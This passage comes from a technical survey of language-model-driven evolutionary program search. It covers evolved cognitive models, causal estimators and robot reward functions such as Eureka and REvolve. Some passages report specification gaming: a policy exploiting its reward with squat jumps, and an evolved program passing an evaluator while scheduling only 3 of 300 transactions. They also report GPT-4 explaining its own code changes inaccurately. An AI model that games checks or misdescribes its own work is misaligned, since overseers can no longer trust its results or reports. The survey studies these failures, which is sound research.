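The programs in EvoTrace grew only modestly, unlike those in classic genetic programming, where bloat made the results hard to read. In the median run on the mathematical tasks, the best program was 1.33 times as long as the starting program. The number of numerical constants grew by a factor of 1.70, so the added code is denser in constants, which are the hardest numbers to explain. The contest programs started out long and stayed about the same length.

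Van Stein and colleagues found that code grew more steadily in loops that evolve whole optimisation algorithms, especially with GPT-4o. More complex programs tended to score better on general optimisation and bin packing but worse on the travelling salesperson problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), so length alone is a poor sign of bloat.

These graphs show only the structure of the code. As van Stein and colleagues point out, a badly tuned program and a well-tuned one with the same structure appear at the same point. Such graphs would miss most of the changes that EvoTrace records.

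### How much the search itself contributes

A program's history explains it better if the history was needed to produce it. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. In independent sampling, the language model writes up to 2,000 programs from the same prompt, without seeing earlier ones, and the best is selected. In sequential sampling, it writes 20 programs at a time, and each new prompt includes three random programs from the previous batch that ran without errors. Neither method favours programs with higher scores until the final selection.

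All three methods had the same prompts and a budget of 20 dollars for each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of them and sequential sampling on six. These are five of the problems:

| Problem | Better score | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
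| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each problem, which is weak evidence for a method that depends heavily on chance. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods 40 times on each of five tasks. On one task, the method with the worst expected result from a single run had the best result when all 40 runs counted. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search methods using more than three million model calls. None was reliably best, and versions of OpenEvolve generally did worse than simpler methods.

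Evolution has a clear advantage on some problems. A second paper by Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared evolution with independent sampling using the same total number of tokens read and written. Evolution's prompts contain earlier programs, so each of its attempts used about six times as many tokens. Evolution won 11 of the 15 comparisons by at most 5%, narrowly lost one, and won the other three by 23% to 28%. It was still improving when the comparison ended, so larger budgets might widen its lead.

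All three large wins were on the Heilbronn problem, which also gave the most striking result in the tuning experiment. Evolution may do well there partly because it keeps adjusting constants, which independent sampling cannot do.

Before checking the programs, Oved and colleagues had measured a far larger advantage for evolution on a scheduling task, where one evolved program scored five times as high as the best independent sample. That program had scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions, and the evaluator did not detect the omission. When they excluded such programs, the advantage fell to 2%.

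An even simpler loop may be enough to benefit from building on earlier work. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) kept only the best program so far and asked the model for hundreds of edits to it in each round. This produced the best published circle packing after 14 rounds, as well as a better result than AlphaEvolve's on a second problem and a worse one on a third. The history is also easy to follow because every winner comes from a single chain of edits, with at most one per round, so the lineage of the record packing has at most 14 steps.

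Human input can matter more than any of these choices. ShinkaEvolve's usual prompt for circle packing includes expert hints, such as placing circles at the corners. It found its best packing in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of three without them.

The effect is even larger for the uncertainty inequality, where the task is to minimize a bound by choosing the weights in a sum of standard functions. Earlier mathematicians had reached 0.3523 with four terms, and AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the comparison lowered this to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rescaled the functions to avoid numerical errors and allowed eight terms. With the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one. The number of terms is fixed in the evaluator, which the search cannot edit, so the most valuable change would not appear in any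 program's lineage.

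## Programs evolved as scientific models

A scientific model has to predict data, but researchers want it mainly for what it suggests about the process that produced the data. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) adapted FunSearch to evolve such models from the recorded choices of people, rats and fruit flies. Researchers have to understand a model of learning for it to serve its purpose, whereas a bin-packing rule can save bins even if nobody understands it.

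### Predicting the next choice

The subjects performed bandit tasks, in which they choose repeatedly between a few options and learn from the rewards which to prefer. In the standard kind of hand-made model, the subject keeps a value for each option and tends to choose options with high values. After each choice, the value of the chosen option moves part of the way towards the reward:

new value = old value + a × (reward − old value)

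Here a is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1.

An evolved program makes the same kind of prediction using its own rules. It takes the latest choice and reward, plus a memory of earlier trials, and returns a probability for each option and an updated memory. The language model writes the rules but does not set numbers such as learning rates. A separate optimiser fits these to each subject, because one rat may learn faster than another.

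Castro and colleagues found that the evolved programs predicted choices better than the best existing model for each species. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues extended this work in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (2026) with DataDIVER, which uses AlphaEvolve instead of FunSearch. They evolved programs on half of the subjects in each dataset and tested them on the other half. For each test subject, they fitted the program's free parameters on half of the sessions and scored it on the rest, then swapped the halves. Each fly had only one session, so they fitted the parameters to many flies together.

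The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the program gave to the choices the subject made. If it gave 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 to three choices, it scores 0.54. Guessing among four options scores 0.25.

Kasenberg and colleagues compared their best-fitting programs with hand-made models and with recurrent neural networks (RNNs), which keep a memory from one trial to the next as a list of numbers. The differences below are in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

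| Task | Against the hand-made model | Against the best RNN |
|---|---|---|
| People choose among four keys for 1 to 100 points | +5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats choose between two ports | +0.50 | No significant difference |
| Flies choose between two odours | +0.51 | +0.14 |
| Monkeys choose among three images, with new ones appearing at times | +0.47 | +1.0 |
| Rats make a choice that affects the reward through a chance event | +1.4 | +0.17 |

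The programs and the networks performed about equally well overall. On the monkey data, the network did worse than even the hand-made model, probably because the dataset was small. On the human data, the network did better than the program, even though the program's parameters were fitted to each person and the network was trained on everyone's sessions together. Human choices therefore contain some regularity that the evolved programs did not capture.

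Castro announced the first study in a 2025 thread, *Can LLMs be used to discover interpretable models of human and animal behavior?*, and described its programs as on par with an RNN. The later paper, by largely the same team, says that earlier searches of this kind had not matched neural networks.

Predicting one choice at a time is a lenient test, because the program always receives the subject's real history. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore also let the programs perform the tasks themselves, and measured how earlier choices and rewards affected the next choice. The best-fitting programs closely reproduced the subjects' patterns, many of which the hand-made models missed.

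### What simplicity costs

DataDIVER first evolves programs for fit alone. A second search then simplifies them, rejecting any program whose fit falls below a set floor. It measures complexity by Halstead effort, which estimates from the symbols in a program how hard it is to understand:

effort = N·log₂(η₁ + η₂) × (η₁/2)·(N₂/η₂)

N is the total number of symbols, η₁ is the number of different operators (such as + and =), and η₂ is the number of different operands (variables and constants). N₂ is the total number of operands, counting repeats. Ignoring brackets, the rule `q = r` has an effort of 2.4, and `q = q + a*(r - q)` has an effort of 84. The second rule is harder for a person, but not nearly 35 times as hard, so the measure is only a rough guide.

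The floors require a program to keep 50%, 75% or 90% of the improvement that the best program made over the hand-made model.

| Program | Improvement it must keep | Halstead effort, compared with the best-fitting program | The researchers' own experience of reading it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-fitting | – | 100% | Very long and repetitive |
| High floor | 90% | 30% | Often not fully understandable |
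| Medium floor | 75% | 14% | Understandable with moderate effort |
| Low floor | 50% | 9.8% | Readily understandable |

The programs that rival neural networks are therefore not easy to read. On the human data, a low-floor program may score about three percentage points lower. Still, 54 of the 58 evolved programs, including simplified ones, fitted significantly better than the hand-made models, and the low-floor programs had on average only 59% of those models' Halstead effort.

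After the search, another language model rewrote the simplified programs with clearer names, comments and numbered sections. In an automatic check on random inputs, 41 of 43 rewritten programs gave the same outputs as before. The check could not detect misleading comments, and the researchers judged readability themselves without testing other readers.

A small model can also be a neural network rather than a program. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) found that recurrent networks with one to four units often outperform classical cognitive models.

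### A program for human choices

For each dataset, Kasenberg and colleagues combined the main mechanisms of the evolved programs into one "synthesis" program by hand. For the four-key task, its main updates after each choice are roughly these:

```
average:         move part of the way towards the latest reward
value[chosen]:   replace with the latest reward
value[others]:   move part of the way towards average
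repeat[chosen]:  increase
repeat[others]:  reset to 0
```

The variable `value` holds the expected reward for each key, `average` tracks recent rewards from all keys, and `repeat` is a tendency to press the same key again regardless of reward. The program is more likely to choose a key as its `value` and `repeat` rise.

Standard models also keep a value for each option, and many include a tendency to repeat choices. Recent analyses of the same data had already suggested that people remember the last reward from an option instead of averaging over many. The unusual parts are the drift of unchosen keys towards the average and the sudden reset of `repeat`.

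The researchers had to test the program as well as read it to understand how it worked. At first they took the update of the chosen value for the standard gradual rule. They then ran automatic ablations, which delete a line, set a result to zero or one, or remove one side of an operation, and rescore the program each time. Replacing the old value outright worked equally well, so the code, though readable, included a learning mechanism that was unnecessary for its predictions.

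The simplified rule makes a surprising prediction. Suppose all values and the average start at 40, every partial update goes halfway, and a person presses key B twice. The table shows how far B's value then lies above the others under each rule.

| First reward from B | Second reward from B | B's lead under the standard rule | B's lead under the evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 5 | 7.5 |
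| 80 | 50 | 15 | −2.5 |

Under the standard rule, a high first reward makes B more attractive. Under the evolved rule, the second reward overwrites the first in B's value, but the first has also raised the average, which pulls up the values of the other keys. A high reward two trials ago should therefore encourage switching. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. The most recent reward from a key encouraged people to stay with it, while rewards from two to ten trials earlier encouraged them to switch.

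The researchers also tested the reset of `repeat`. When people left a key after a run of presses, the chance that they returned to it on the next trial rose with the length of the run up to five presses, then fell. In the hand-made model, the chance kept rising over almost the whole range of run lengths. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because only two of the evolved programs had the reset, and the researchers chose it for the synthesis program partly because it reproduced this pattern. Both tests also used the same dataset on which the programs had been evolved.

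Kasenberg and colleagues can describe what the unusual rules do, but the choices alone do not show why human memory would work this way. They could not fully explain even what the code did in many high-floor programs.

### Good predictions from the wrong mechanism

Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, object that a program can predict choices well while describing an impossible process. For example, a program that receives a whole session at once might use a later reward to predict an earlier choice. DataDIVER's programs cannot do this because they receive only past trials.

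Kwon and colleagues built a loop called DisCo that checks whether programs use data from later trials to predict earlier ones. It randomly alters the later data and rejects a program if its earlier predictions change. It also bans negative list indices, because in Python index −1 is the last item, so a program could read the final trial while predicting the first.

Different parameter values can also give identical predictions. If a program multiplies each reward by one number and then by another, 2 and 3 have the same effect as 1 and 6, so neither number can measure a personal trait such as sensitivity to reward. DisCo looks for strongly correlated parameters and prompts the language model to merge or remove them. It also compares the fitted parameters with separate psychological measures of the same people. The parameters and measures were less consistently associated without the check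 for impossible programs.

None of these tests can prove that a mechanism is real, though some conclusions depend on it. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026) compares programs that AlphaEvolve fitted to how people and language models play against simple bots. It concludes that strong language models win more because they keep more complex models of their opponents. That follows only if the programs' structure resembles what the players do.

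Kasenberg and colleagues call their programs candidate hypotheses and accept that they may not match the brain's mechanisms. They think the decisive tests would be new kinds of experiment. The usual model for the monkeys adds a novelty bonus to an image's value, so novelty and reward fade at the same rate. Eight of nine simplified programs tracked the two separately, which better fits the monkeys' strong initial interest in new images. If the brain does the same, recordings should show separate signals for novelty and value.

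Separate runs often give different programs with similar scores, as replayed prompts did in recorded runs. Castro's thread reports this for the first study. Kasenberg and colleagues respond by comparing programs across runs and testing the parts that matter for fit. Agreement across runs is useful evidence, but the nine monkey programs came from only three initial searches, all using the same language model. The prompts sometimes asked for ideas common in the literature, so a familiar mechanism may recur because it is well known. Recurrence is stronger evidence for an unfamiliar mechanism, such as the separate novelty variable.

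### Programs that stand in for genomic networks

In genomics, neural networks predict how active a DNA sequence will be, but they rarely show which features matter. *LLMGEN* (2025) evolves short Python programs as readable substitutes. Its starting programs use the sequence features that seemed most important for prediction. The datasets include results from experiments that silence parts of the genome, measure how strongly sequences switch on genes, or map which stretches of DNA are accessible.

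The evolved rules were competitive with deep learning models, and they recovered known motifs (short DNA patterns with a biological function) and known interactions between them. This recovery supports the rules beyond their fit to the data, but only to a limited extent, because the motifs could have come from the starting features or the language model's training. The rules also suggested new mechanisms, which laboratory experiments could test. Rules used as a substitute for a neural network can fail if they don't match how the network makes its predictions, or if they do but the network relies on a misleading correlation.

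### Causal estimators and known methods

*InferenceEvolve* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) evolved programs that estimate the effect of a treatment, such as job training's effect on earnings. Nobody can observe what a trainee would have earned without the training, so researchers test estimators on partly simulated data for which they know the true effect. Wang and colleagues evolved programs on some simulated datasets from each benchmark and scored the final programs on others.

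On a benchmark from a 2022 competition, the best evolved program had a smaller error than 51 of the 58 human submissions. The typical evolved program was also better calibrated, with 90% intervals that contained the true effect 84% of the time, compared with 57% for the typical human submission.

Wang and colleagues had three language models classify the 96 final programs, and two graduate students reviewed the results. The models agreed on the broad family of method for 84 programs, but on the closest published method for only 42. The programs were mostly known methods with added refinements. Their median length was 104 lines, compared with 54 for programs the language models wrote without evolution.

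Different families were common on different benchmarks, but the search may not have discovered all of this from the data, because the prompts contained hints about which families to use. For a benchmark based on a study of premature infants, the prompt suggested three families by name, and 21 of the 24 final programs belonged to two of them.

Recognising a program's family still helps a reader, because statisticians know when many of these methods work. For example, a doubly robust estimator combines a model of the outcome with a model of who receives treatment, and with enough data it is accurate if either model is correct. An evolved refinement can weaken this protection. Fifteen of the 96 programs used a constant or another crude substitute for the model of who receives treatment, which could leave a doubly robust estimator dependent on the outcome model alone.

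Such details matter most on real data, where the true effect is unknown and the evaluator has to use a substitute score. Wang and colleagues tested substitutes calculated only from observable data. On the premature infant benchmark, the substitute score correlated at 0.97 with the true score. On another benchmark the correlation was 0.50, and no program evolved with the substitute beat the best standard method.

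## Eureka and the evolution of reward functions for robots

Unlike an evolved cognitive model, which makes its own predictions, a reward function only trains a neural network, so a search can evaluate it only by what the network learns to do. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a loop for evolving reward functions for simulated robots, and it remains the main point of comparison for later methods. Its results date from October 2023 and rely on GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed.

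### Why rewards are hard to write

The obvious reward for a task, given only for success, is often too rare to learn from. Suppose two robot hands must throw and catch an object, and the agent receives 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise. An untrained agent moves almost at random, so it hardly ever makes a catch. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Design Process* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on a benchmark of 20 two-handed tasks, policies trained only on success or failure succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 45.9% for policies trained on expert-written rewards.

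The experts' reward functions also give credit for partial progress, such as moving a hand towards the object. But an agent may earn this credit in a way that nobody intended. In one of Ma and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4 wrote a reward function to make a humanoid robot run as fast as possible. It rewarded forward speed and penalized energy use, joints bent to their limits, and tipping over. Every term is sensible, but the robot learned to travel in squat jumps. Jumping forwards also earns the reward for speed, and no term required the legs to alternate.

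Ma and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the results were sub-optimal.

### How Eureka searches

Eureka automates the trial and error. It looks for a reward function R that maximises F(A(R)), where A(R) is the policy that results from training with R, and F is a separate task score, such as the robot's speed or its rate of success. Each iteration has five steps:

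1. The prompt gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's source code that computes the observations. The code shows which variables a reward can use, such as the positions of the fingertips. It leaves out any existing reward.
2. GPT-4 independently writes 16 reward functions. Some crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Eureka trains a policy with PPO on each working reward.
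4. The task score ranks the policies, and Eureka keeps only the reward that produced the best one.
5. The next prompt contains that reward and a summary of how training went, which Ma and colleagues call reward reflection.

The separate task score is necessary because each candidate reward function has its own scale. If Eureka compared the rewards that the agents collected, multiplying all of a function's rewards by 100 could make it rank first.

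For the reflection, every reward function must return each of its components as well as their total. The summary lists the value of each component at ten points during training, along with the task score and the length of the attempts. The prompt also gives GPT-4 some rules of thumb, such as to rescale, rewrite or drop a component that barely changes.

For each task, Eureka makes five independent runs of five iterations each, so it tries up to 400 reward functions. Each run took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors. The final evaluation uses the best reward function in five new training runs. Unlike FunSearch, Eureka keeps no large database of programs, and it shows GPT-4 only one earlier reward function at a time.

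### A reward before and after reflection

In one run on the humanoid task, the second iteration produced this reward, shown here without its formatting code:

```
velocity_reward = exp(forward_velocity / 1.0)
posture_reward  = exp(torso_height / 1.0)
total_reward    = velocity_reward + posture_reward
```

The first line pays for speed, and the payment grows exponentially. The second pays for keeping the torso high, so that the robot stays upright. The third adds the two. The numbers after the division signs are "temperatures", and a larger temperature makes a component respond less strongly. The reflection included these values:

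| | First checkpoint | Fifth | Tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| `velocity_reward` | 1.05 | 101.08 | 204.21 |
| `posture_reward` | 3.26 | 3.27 | 3.27 |
| Task score | −0.05 | 3.20 | 3.67 |

GPT-4 concluded that the posture component had little effect because it hardly varied. It changed both temperatures and added a charge for energy:

```
velocity_reward = exp(forward_velocity / 5.0)
posture_reward  = exp(torso_height / 10.0)
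energy_reward   = -exp(norm(actions) / 5.0)
total_reward    = velocity_reward + posture_reward + energy_reward
```

At first sight, the second line makes the problem worse, because a higher temperature makes posture matter less. But the change to the first line is far more drastic, as two examples show:

| Change in behaviour | Loss under the old reward | Loss under the new reward |
|---|---|---|
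| Speed falls from 5 to 4 metres per second | 93.8 | 0.49 |
| Torso drops from 1.2 to 0.8 metres | 1.09 | 0.044 |

Dropping the torso used to reduce the reward about 1/86 as much as slowing down did, and now reduces it about 1/11 as much. Posture therefore matters roughly eight times more relative to speed. A reader can work this out from the code, but probably wouldn't see it immediately.

The best task score rose from 3.79 to 4.37. GPT-4 made three changes at once and each reward had only one training run, so it is hard to tell which change was responsible. The diagnosis is also uncertain. The posture component may have stayed constant because the robot was already upright, perhaps because each attempt ended soon after a fall.

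### Explanations that contradict the code

GPT-4 explains each change in words, but these explanations are sometimes wrong. In a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation, GPT-4 added what it described as a penalty for high rotation speeds. For a speed s above 5, the code subtracts exp(−10(s − 5)) from the reward. The penalty is 0.37 at a speed of 5.1 but only 0.00005 at 6, so it almost disappears when the object spins faster. The task score still rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

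Another case began with a human-written reward for passing an object between two hands. The reward was exp(−10d − 0.2r), where d is the object's distance from its target and r is its rotation error. The reflection showed that r hardly changed during training. GPT-4 wrote that it would make the reward more sensitive to rotation and leave the distance component unchanged. The new reward was in effect exp(−12.5d − 0.1r), which halved the weight on rotation and raised the weight on distance.

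The success rate rose from 33% to 64%. The task score for this problem depends only on distance, so the edit may have worked because it did the opposite of what GPT-4's output had described.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on nine tasks from Isaac Gym, NVIDIA's robot simulator, and on the 20 two-handed tasks, a benchmark called Dexterity. The tasks involve ten kinds of robot. To compare tasks with different units, they used a normalised score:

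normalised score = (score with Eureka's reward − S) / |score with the human-written reward − S|

S is the score a policy reaches when it trains directly on the task score. A result of 0 means the tested reward did no better than S, and 1 means it matched the human-written reward.

Across the 29 tasks, Eureka's rewards were on average 52% better than the human ones. For this average, Ma and colleagues limited each normalised score to between 0 and 3 because a few were extreme, such as the 11.98 scored by one reward for opening a cabinet drawer. They also report that Eureka outperformed the human rewards on 83% of the tasks. This figure appears to include ties, since it matches the 24 tasks on which they describe Eureka as better than or on par with people.

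Eureka had one advantage in the comparison, because it picked each reward from up to 400 candidates using the same score that decided the result. The human rewards also had an advantage, because the PPO settings had been tuned for them. When Yang and colleagues later ran Eureka with the model DeepSeek-V3, its average success rate on Dexterity was 46.6%, barely above the 45.9% for human rewards. Eureka's advantage on these tasks may therefore depend on the language model and the search budget.

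Ma and colleagues also tested Eureka with parts removed or changed. Two rounds of 16 samples gave better rewards than one round of 32, so building on an earlier reward helped. When the feedback included the task score but not the values of the reward components, the average normalised score on the Isaac tasks fell by 28.6%, and the loss was greater for robots with many joints. Eureka did worse with GPT-3.5 than with GPT-4 but still matched or beat the human-written rewards on most Isaac tasks.

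Eureka's best-known demonstration is a simulated five-fingered hand that spins a pen. Eureka first evolved a reward for turning the pen to random orientations, and PPO trained a policy with it. Further training with the same reward taught the policy a fixed sequence of orientations that make up a spin. The hand then completed many spins in a row. Policies trained only on random orientations, or on the full sequence from the start, could not complete one. The result depended on the order of training as well as the evolved reward.

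### How far the rewards differ from human ones

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka had merely rewritten familiar rewards. They calculated the human and evolved rewards for every step of a training run and measured the correlation between them. Most correlations were weak, and they tended to be weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative even though the evolved reward worked better. Ma and colleagues think these rewards reflect new design principles that may run counter to human intuition.

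The reward for opening a drawer, with a correlation of −0.30, is easy to understand. The robot gets up to 1 point for bringing the gripper to the handle, up to 1 for closing the fingers around it, and exp(20x) for opening the drawer by x metres. At 0.39 metres, which counts as success, the last term is about 2,440 and far outweighs the other two.

A mistake in the reward code may partly explain the negative correlation of −0.26 for turning an object in the hand. The code compares two orientations by calculating a number x, which is 1 or −1 if they match and 0 if they are 180 degrees apart. It then takes the smaller of x and 1 − x as the error. The error is zero both when x = 1 and when x = 0, so an object facing the wrong way can earn the same orientation reward as a perfect match. When x is negative, the formula favours a match, which may be why training still produced a policy with a normalised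 score of 1.45, well above the human level.

Correlation can also exaggerate the difference between two rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, instead uses a distance that ignores certain differences with no effect on which policy is best. A distance of 0 means two rewards favour the same policies, and unrelated rewards are about 0.7 apart. On ten robot arm tasks, rewards from a rerun of Eureka were only about 0.2 from the human-written ones. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding, because the tasks were different, but some of Eureka's apparent novelty may have come from measuring it with correlation.

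Later iterations did not bring the rewards closer to the human ones, and the closer rewards did not train better policies.

### Correcting a reward in plain language

Some goals, such as running with a natural gait, are hard to express as a score. For these, a person can watch the robot and write a comment that replaces the automatic reflection. GPT-4 then writes one new reward function instead of 16.

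Ma and colleagues used this method on the robot that moved in squat jumps. After the first comment, GPT-4 added a reward for alternating the legs, and the robot began to waddle like a duck with a low torso. After the second, GPT-4 penalised a low torso, and the robot hopped on one foot. The third revision discouraged hopping but dropped the penalty for a low torso, so the person asked for the penalty to be restored. Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students videos of the final robot and of one trained with Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the robot trained with comments, although it ran a little slower.

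The comments were only about the robot's behaviour, so mistakes in the code could go uncorrected. One line, labelled as a penalty for having both feet off the ground, reads entries 54 and 55 of the observations. According to the simulator code that Ma and colleagues print, these are forces at two of the joints, and the force sensors begin 21 entries later. The mistake remained in every later version of the reward.

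### Separating the terms from their weights

In Eureka, the language model both chooses the terms of a reward and sets the numbers in them. Yang and colleagues found that it often set the numbers badly. On the Isaac tasks, they report that Eureka's performance got worse during the search in 23% of cases, and that in three-quarters of these the model had changed only the numbers. Sometimes it kept switching between the same few settings, much as lines were deleted and restored in the runs recorded by Pelleriti and colleagues.

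In one method, the language model proposes the terms of the reward functions. Before any training, the method discards reward functions that contain the same terms as others. Bayesian optimisation then sets the weights by training policies with different values, with more tuning for terms that appear in few of the model's samples.

| Benchmark | Eureka's result | Result with separate tuning | Training runs, Eureka | Training runs, separate tuning |
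|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac (normalised score) | 1.607 | 3.424 | 68.7 | 39.5 |
| Dexterity (success rate) | 0.466 | 0.675 | 80.1 | 57.8 |
| ManiSkill2 (success rate) | 0.449 | 0.792 | 98.7 | 32.3 |

The last two columns show the average number of policies each method trained to reach its best reward. The success rates are firmer evidence than the Isaac average, which one task with an extreme normalised score can dominate. When Yang and colleagues kept the two steps separate but let the language model choose the weights, the results were worse, so the optimiser accounted for much of the gain.

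*R* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2025) also separates choosing a reward's terms from setting their weights. Its search can move a whole term from one reward into another, as crossover does in genetic programming. To set the weights, a language model writes small programs that compare short stretches of robot behaviour. *R* uses a comparison only if at least three of five programs agree, then fits the weights to the comparisons it keeps. It reports faster learning and higher success than Eureka on eight tasks. *ERFSL* (2026) separates the steps in a similar way, and reports that a baseline modelled on Eureka changed weights in small, fairly random steps and needed many more iterations.

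### More elaborate searches

Eureka discards all but one reward from each batch, and several later methods are designed to make better use of the rest. *RF-Agent* (2026) arranges past rewards in a tree and chooses which branch to extend. REvolve keeps a population of rewards divided among several islands. *Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) lets a language model agent search the complete record of scores, training curves and error messages before it writes the next rewards.

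They compared six methods on ten two-handed tasks, with the same language model and 128 reward functions per task:

| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent with the full record | 0.918 |
| Eureka | 0.792 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 |
| REvolve | 0.655 |
| Li, Hao and colleagues' method | 0.640 |

The agent did best, and Eureka came second, ahead of four methods that each have a more complicated rule for choosing parents. The agent depended on a capable model and gained almost nothing with one that did not reason before answering.

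*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compared six published methods on up to 21 tasks and found a different ranking. Claude Opus 5 wrote the reward functions, and all but one method trained 40 policies per search. REvolve was the strongest overall, and the others performed similarly. How much a particular search rule helps therefore seems to depend heavily on the tasks, the model and the budget.

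The same study tested 30 individual design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- showing the model the last four rounds of the conversation;
- summarising the feedback;
- ranking rewards by task success;
- evaluating the policy from the point in training at which it earned the most of its own reward.

Feedback on each reward component, the central idea of reward reflection, was not among them. The results varied widely between tasks, so this doesn't show that the feedback is useless. Newer models may need it less than GPT-4 did, and Eureka's original test used robots with more joints, where the feedback had helped most.

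More iterations also brought diminishing returns. Most rewards are weighted sums, and the later rounds mainly adjusted the weights. When Eureka was limited to 16 reward functions, writing them all at once worked about as well on seven of ten tasks as improving them over several rounds. On the other three, a single round did worst. Evolution therefore seems to help mainly on tasks that the model's first attempts do not solve.

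## What a readable reward function shows about the policy trained on it

Eureka's reward functions are readable, but a neural network controls the robot. Reading the code can show what it rewards. Judging whether that matches the designer's goal also requires knowing what the designer wanted, which the code may record badly. Finding out what the network does requires watching the policy or looking inside the network.

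### Human preferences in place of a score

Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues (2024) replaced Eureka's coded task score with human judgement. Their system, REvolve, evolved reward functions for driving a simulated car, making a humanoid robot run and opening a door with a robot hand.

For the driving task, ten raters each compared 20 pairs of videos per generation. They chose the better driver in each pair and ticked boxes for what it did well or badly. REvolve converted the choices into Elo ratings, as used in chess, where beating a highly rated opponent counts for more, and used these ratings as the fitness of the reward functions. To make new reward functions, the language model either changed one component of an existing one or combined components from several.

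In one example, the raters approved of a car's lane keeping and turns but not of its steering, which wasn't smooth. The reward included a bonus of exp(−σ/0.1), where σ measures how much the steering varied, and the language model changed it to exp(−(σ/0.1)²). The new formula penalizes small corrections less and large ones more, as described in the model's explanation. But it also gives a very erratic driver less reward for steering more smoothly. With the function's temperature setting at 1, reducing σ from 0.3 to 0.2 used to add 0.086 to the bonus and now adds only 0.018.

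The best driving reward evolved with human feedback reached a fitness score of 0.84, compared with 0.81 for the best from the automatic version, which used a hand-designed score. For the humanoid, the average speed was 5.67 with human feedback and 4.71 with the automatic version. These figures describe single best rewards, so they are weak evidence that human feedback works better. REvolve came first in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, which tested only the automatic version.

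The raters judged videos and never saw the reward code, so their answers show which behaviour they preferred, but not whether anyone could understand the rewards.

### A driving reward with idle terms

The best driving reward from REvolve looks easy to understand. It has penalties for collisions and for driving too slowly, and bonuses for speed, lane position and smooth steering. Shortened, it works like this:

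```
if the car has collided:   total = -100
else if speed < 4.5:       total = -10
else:                      total = speed_bonus + lane_bonus + steering_bonus
reward = total, limited to the range from -1 to 1
```

The speed bonus is between 1.52 and 1.76 when the speed is from 9 to 10.5, and 0.24 otherwise. The lane bonus is at most 1 and the steering bonus at most 0.5. The last line of the code changes the effect of all these numbers:

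| Situation | Total | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | −100 | −1 |
| Speed of 4 | −10 | −1 |
| Speed of 9.75, centred, steady steering | 3.26 | 1 |
| Speed of 9.75, far off centre, erratic steering | 1.76 | 1 |
| Speed of 8, centred, steady steering | 1.74 | 1 |
| Speed of 8, far off centre, erratic steering | 0.24 | 0.24 |

At the target speed, the car gets the full reward, so the bonuses for lane position and steering matter only at other speeds. In a single step, a collision lowers the reward no more than driving slowly does, although it may lower the total reward more if it ends the attempt.

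The best reward from the automatic version has a similar flaw. The car earns the maximum at any speed of at least 4.5 if it has a clear view of 20 units ahead and does not collide.

Both rewards still trained policies with high driving scores. Perhaps a car that leaves its lane soon hits something, so the collision penalty teaches lane keeping indirectly. A reader who saw the car drive well and then read the code would probably credit the lane bonus, even though it has no effect at the target speed.

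### A safety instruction and a real robot

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) trained policies on evolved rewards in simulation and transferred them to real robots. One task was to make the Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints, run forward at 2 metres per second.

The prompt for GPT-4 included a safety instruction. It said that the policy would run on a real robot, that the torso should stay level at a height of about 0.34 metres, and that the legs should move smoothly and stay within their joint limits. For comparison, the researchers also ran the search with a prompt that gave only the target speed. The two final rewards were:

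- with the instruction: exp(−|v − 2|) × exp(−5|h − 0.34|) × exp(−5t) × L × exp(−0.1c)
- without it: exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25c − 0.25w

Here v is the forward speed, h the height of the torso, t its tilt, w its speed of rotation and c the change in the robot's commands since the last step. L is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise.

The second reward has no term for height or tilt. The first also multiplies its terms instead of adding them, so good speed cannot make up for a very bad posture. Suppose two robots move smoothly with a level torso, and one runs slightly faster but 10 cm too low:

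| Behaviour | Reward with the instruction | Reward without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.83 m/s, torso 10 cm too low | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 1.70 m/s, torso at the right height | 0.74 | 0.96 |

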